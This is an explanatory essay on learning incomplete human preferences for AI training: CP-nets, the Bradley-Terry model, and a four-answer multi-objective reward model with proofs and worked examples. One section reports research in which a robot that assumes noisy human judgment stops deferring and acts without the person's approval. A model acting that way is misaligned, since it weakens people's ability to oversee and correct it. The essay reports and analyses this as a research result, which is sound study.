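The last row of the table includes every possible question about a pair of outcomes that differ in one attribute. If an attribute can have any number of parents, a single row of its preference table can apply to just one such pair, so in the worst case the robot has to ask every question.

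Gaps double the number of questions because a "no" to "Is A better than B?" no longer implies that B is better, so the robot has to ask the reverse question too. It could avoid this by letting the person answer "neither", but it still couldn't tell from an empty row whether she finds the options equally good or can't compare them. Alanazi and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who prefers one actor to another in comedies and finds them equally good in other films. They represent the viewer's indifference in other films with an empty row.

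### Existing data and unreliable answers

Learning from comparisons that have already been collected is harder, because the robot can't choose the pairs. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that the problem is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, even checking whether a given network agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard when each attribute has at most two parents and each pair differs in at most two attributes. The check is easy if each pair differs in only one attribute, because it only requires looking up one row. Dimopoulos and colleagues also give a method that works under certain assumptions about the comparisons, and prove that the networks it learns accurately predict unseen preferences.

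People also make mistakes or decline to answer. Alanazi and colleagues study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which questions get a wrong answer or none, and repeating a question always brings the same reply. With 20 attributes and at most two parents, 131,072 questions can test a single row. If the adversary can spoil the answers to all of them, no method can learn that row. With no limit on parents, one spoiled answer can be enough to make a row impossible to learn.

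If the bad answers are spread out, the robot can correct them by asking 19 similar questions, each with one of the other attributes changed. At most two of these changes can reverse the preference, so the robot takes the majority answer, which is right even if the person says "I don't know" to 14 of the 19 questions or answers six wrongly.

The guarantee covers only networks with every row filled, so it assumes that an owner who answers "I don't know" has a preference she hasn't stated. If she has thought about Grind and Buy and says that she can't rank them, a vote among similar questions could give her a ranking she has rejected. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* also deals with inconsistent answers, by searching systematically for the attributes that others depend on. It reports tests on synthetic and real data.

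### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually learn a score for each answer instead of a CP-net. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two answers, the model gives the probability that a person chooses A as

1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

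The model cannot represent an incomparable pair. If people choose each answer half of the time, it gives both the same score, as if they were equally good. Suppose Clara chooses law over music half of the time, law with a raise over music half of the time, and law with the raise over law without it 95% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are −0.66 for law, 0 for music and 0.66 for law with the raise.

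| Choice | Clara | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Law over music | 50% | 34% |
| Law with the raise over music | 50% | 66% |
| Law with the raise over law | 95% | 79% |

The model gets all three percentages wrong. It predicts that the raise will often change Clara's choice between law and music, and it underestimates how clearly she prefers more money for the same work. More data of the same kind would not help, since no set of scores fits all three.

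*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common workaround of treating pairs that a person declines to rank as errors and discarding them. The trained model still ranks those pairs, because it scores every answer based on the remaining comparisons. Discarding the pairs also removes the evidence about where the person's values conflict.

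Another approach is to let annotators report ties. Drago and colleagues cite a 2025 result on direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ties usually worsen its performance, but versions based on older statistical models of ties avoid this. These versions still treat a tie as a sign that the answers are about equally good.

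### Forced choices and deferring to people

According to Benavoli and colleagues, someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time and so look irrational. Clara's preferences would violate a standard condition, negative transitivity, even if she never chose at random. Under this condition, if A is better than B, then any third option is either worse than A or better than B. For Clara, the better-paid law career is better than the original one, but music is neither worse than the better-paid career nor better than the original. A learner that assumes complete preferences has to treat this pattern as error.

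This affects whether the robot defers to people in Benavoli and colleagues' game. Suppose the robot proposes a change that it thinks is worth one unit more than the status quo, with a standard deviation of two. Acting at once is then worth 1 on average. If the robot believes the person always recognizes the better option, letting her decide is worth 1.40, because she will block the change when it is worse than the status quo. If it believes her judgment of the difference includes random error with a standard deviation of four, letting her decide is worth only 0.94, so the robot acts without her.

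Forced choices can therefore make the robot less likely to defer to her. This can happen even with options she can compare, because the model assumes the same level of error in all her choices. A robot that sees her change her mind about Grind and Buy may stop consulting her about the vase, even though her preference about the vase is clear.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If asking carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

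One proposal is to learn several utilities at once from choices in which the person may keep more than one option. In one simulation, 100 such choices among 60 options were enough to recover two hidden utility functions, apart from changes of scale that leave each ranking the same. This suggests that a program can learn incomplete preferences when people are free to express them, at least when the number of utilities is known in advance.

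### Training on four possible answers

Drago and colleagues develop this idea for reinforcement learning. An annotator sees two trajectories, such as two recordings of a self-driving car, and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The method assumes that she scores each trajectory on a known number of objectives, such as speed and safety, but the robot receives only her answers.

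A suitable model must meet three requirements. If one of two trajectories is far better on every objective, the most likely answer must be that it is better. If the two are equal on every objective, the most likely answer must be "equally good". If each is far better than the other on some objective, the most likely answer must be "incomparable".

Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss for every answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. When a loss is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a program that keeps reducing the loss ends up at the best fit. The result can be proved for two objectives by assuming that every loss is convex and looking at pairs where one trajectory leads by t on the first objective and trails by t on the second,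 with t running from very negative to very positive.

1. At both extremes, "incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss is bounded. A convex function that is bounded along a whole line is constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability, c, everywhere on the line.
2. When t is zero, "equally good" is more likely than "incomparable", so c is less than 1/2. At the extremes, "equally good" has to be less likely than c. A convex loss allows this only if the probability of "equally good" falls to zero at both ends.
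3. At the extremes, "first is better" and "second is better" then share the remaining 1 − c, which is more than 1/2. Each must be less likely than c, so neither can fall to zero. Their losses are bounded too, so their probabilities are also constant.
4. Three of the four probabilities are constant, so the fourth must be as well. This contradicts step 2.

The loss of convexity may matter less in practice than it seems, because reward models for language models are neural networks, whose training is not convex even with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It matters most for simple models, where developers could otherwise be sure of finding the best fit.

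### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

Drago and colleagues' own model gives each answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For two objectives, let a be the first trajectory's lead on one objective and b its lead on the other, with negative numbers when it trails. The scores are:

- First is better: (a + b)/2
- Second is better: −(a + b)/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ × |a − b|/√2 + β

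The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four answers. α and β represent the annotator's general tendency to call trajectories equal or incomparable, and γ is her sensitivity to conflict. With one objective and only the first two answers available, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

If γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, and the first trajectory leads by 2 on one objective and trails by 2 on the other, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.92/20.57, or about 82%. The table shows this case and three others.

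| Lead on each objective | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 2 and 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 4 and 0.5 | 41% | 0% | 7% | 51% |

In the last case the first trajectory is better on both objectives, but the most likely answer is "incomparable". The model measures conflict by the difference between the first trajectory's leads on the two objectives, and this difference can be large when the objectives disagree or when the first trajectory leads by much more on one than on the other. Drago and colleagues show that keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents such mistakes when there are two objectives. With γ = 0.7, the probability of "first is better" rises to 56% in the last case, but the probability of "incomparable" falls from 82% to 66% when the objectives conflict. For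 three objectives γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, and for four or more no value meets all the requirements.

### What the answers can identify

Drago and colleagues give an upper bound on the error in the predicted answers, assuming that each objective is a weighted sum of known features. If training finds the best possible fit, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The bound also grows with the number of objectives, and going from two to three takes about 3.4 times as many comparisons to keep it the same.

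If training stops at a fit that is only locally best, the bound has an extra term proportional to how often the annotator answers "incomparable". More data does not reduce this term. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people the method is meant for, those whose values conflict most often. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave open whether there is an efficient procedure for three objectives.

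A model can predict people's answers correctly without revealing the objectives behind them. The answers determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives give the same answers, because the model uses only the sum of the leads and their spread. For example, leads of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum and spread as leads of 2, 2 and −1, but in the first case one trajectory is at least as good as the other on every objective, while in the second it is worse on one. No number of comparisons would let the model distinguish the two cases.

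This limits what a robot can do with the learned objectives. It can always find the policies that maximize their sum. With two objectives, every policy it finds by maximizing a weighted average of the learned objectives also maximizes some weighted average of the true ones. It may still miss some good policies. With three objectives, the guarantee is only approximate when the weights are far from equal. Drago and colleagues suspect that four possible answers can't carry enough information about many objectives.

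Asking about each objective separately avoids much of this difficulty. Some developers already collect one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. If an annotator finds one answer more helpful and the other less harmful, researchers can see which objectives conflict without needing an "incomparable" button. But annotators have to do more work, and the method can't reveal conflicts with values they weren't asked about.

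### The fewest objectives behind a partial order

Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows the number of objectives. It would be convenient to work it out from the preferences, by finding the smallest number of scores such that one outcome is better than another exactly when it is at least as high on every score and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this number the dimension of the partial order.

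The dimension can be smaller than the number of attributes. Grind, Buy and Rush differ in three attributes, but the rankings Grind, Buy, Rush and Buy, Grind, Rush are enough to represent the owner's preferences over them. All 16 possible outcomes of the errand require four rankings:

1. The outcome that meets only the coffee goal is incomparable with the outcome that meets every goal except coffee. At least one ranking must therefore put the coffee-only outcome higher. The same applies to the vase, the money and the quiet.
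2. Suppose a single ranking did this for both coffee and the vase. It would put "only coffee" above "everything except coffee", which is at least as good as "only the vase".
3. It would also put "only the vase" above "everything except the vase", which is at least as good as "only coffee". "Only coffee" would then rank above itself.
4. Each goal therefore needs its own ranking.

There is no such shortcut in general. A program has to assign the two possible orders of every incomparable pair to different rankings, and each assignment restricts the others because a ranking can't contain a cycle. With two rankings, each choice forces the next, so the program soon finds a solution or a contradiction, but with three it may have to try very many combinations, as when coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring countries match. Drago and colleagues cite proofs that even deciding whether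 three rankings are enough is NP-complete.

This result concerns the worst case and assumes exact answers. A developer can instead train models with two, three and four objectives and see which best predicts held-out comparisons. But if the answers are noisy, an extra objective may fit people's mistakes instead of their values. The identification problem also begins at three objectives.

### Whether the gaps are worth learning

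Learning where people's preferences are incomplete requires asking them more questions and makes training harder. It also produces a range of policies instead of one, so someone still needs a rule for choosing among them. The benefit is greatest when there are two well-understood objectives and the stakes are high enough to justify having a person make the final choice.

The learned gaps also don't protect attributes that are missing from the model, because they only represent conflicts between values the model includes. Suppose a robot learns separate scores for speed and cost, but its features don't include the vase. It will then rank an errand that is faster and cheaper but breaks the vase above one that leaves the vase intact. The preference "faster is better, all else being equal" would have left the two unranked, as long as the vase counted as part of "all else". A list of scores can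 therefore be a proxy, just as a single score can.

It is also hard to know what an annotator means by "incomparable". She may see a real conflict, or she may be tired, confused by the question or short of information. Drago and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but model only conflict. They cite psychological experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, but also when the options were about equally attractive. In a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were allowed to put off a choice chose more consistently than people who had to decide, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than a model of ordinary rational choice. This is good evidence that some refusals to choose are meaningful, but it doesn't show which ones.

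The four-answer model can partly test whether "incomparable" answers reflect conflicting values. If they do, they should become more common as the differences between the trajectories grow. An annotator who chooses "incomparable" at random should do so about equally often for small and large differences, and β can account for these random answers. But an annotator who gives up whenever a comparison is difficult would look much like one with conflicting values, because large conflicts are often difficult to judge.

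When an annotator refuses to choose between options, developers could check why by repeating some questions when she is rested, giving her more information, and adding the same small improvement to each option in turn. If she still refuses each time, the most plausible explanation is a gap in her preferences. These checks multiply the number of questions, so they are practical for a few important choices but not for the many thousands of comparisons that a reward model may need.
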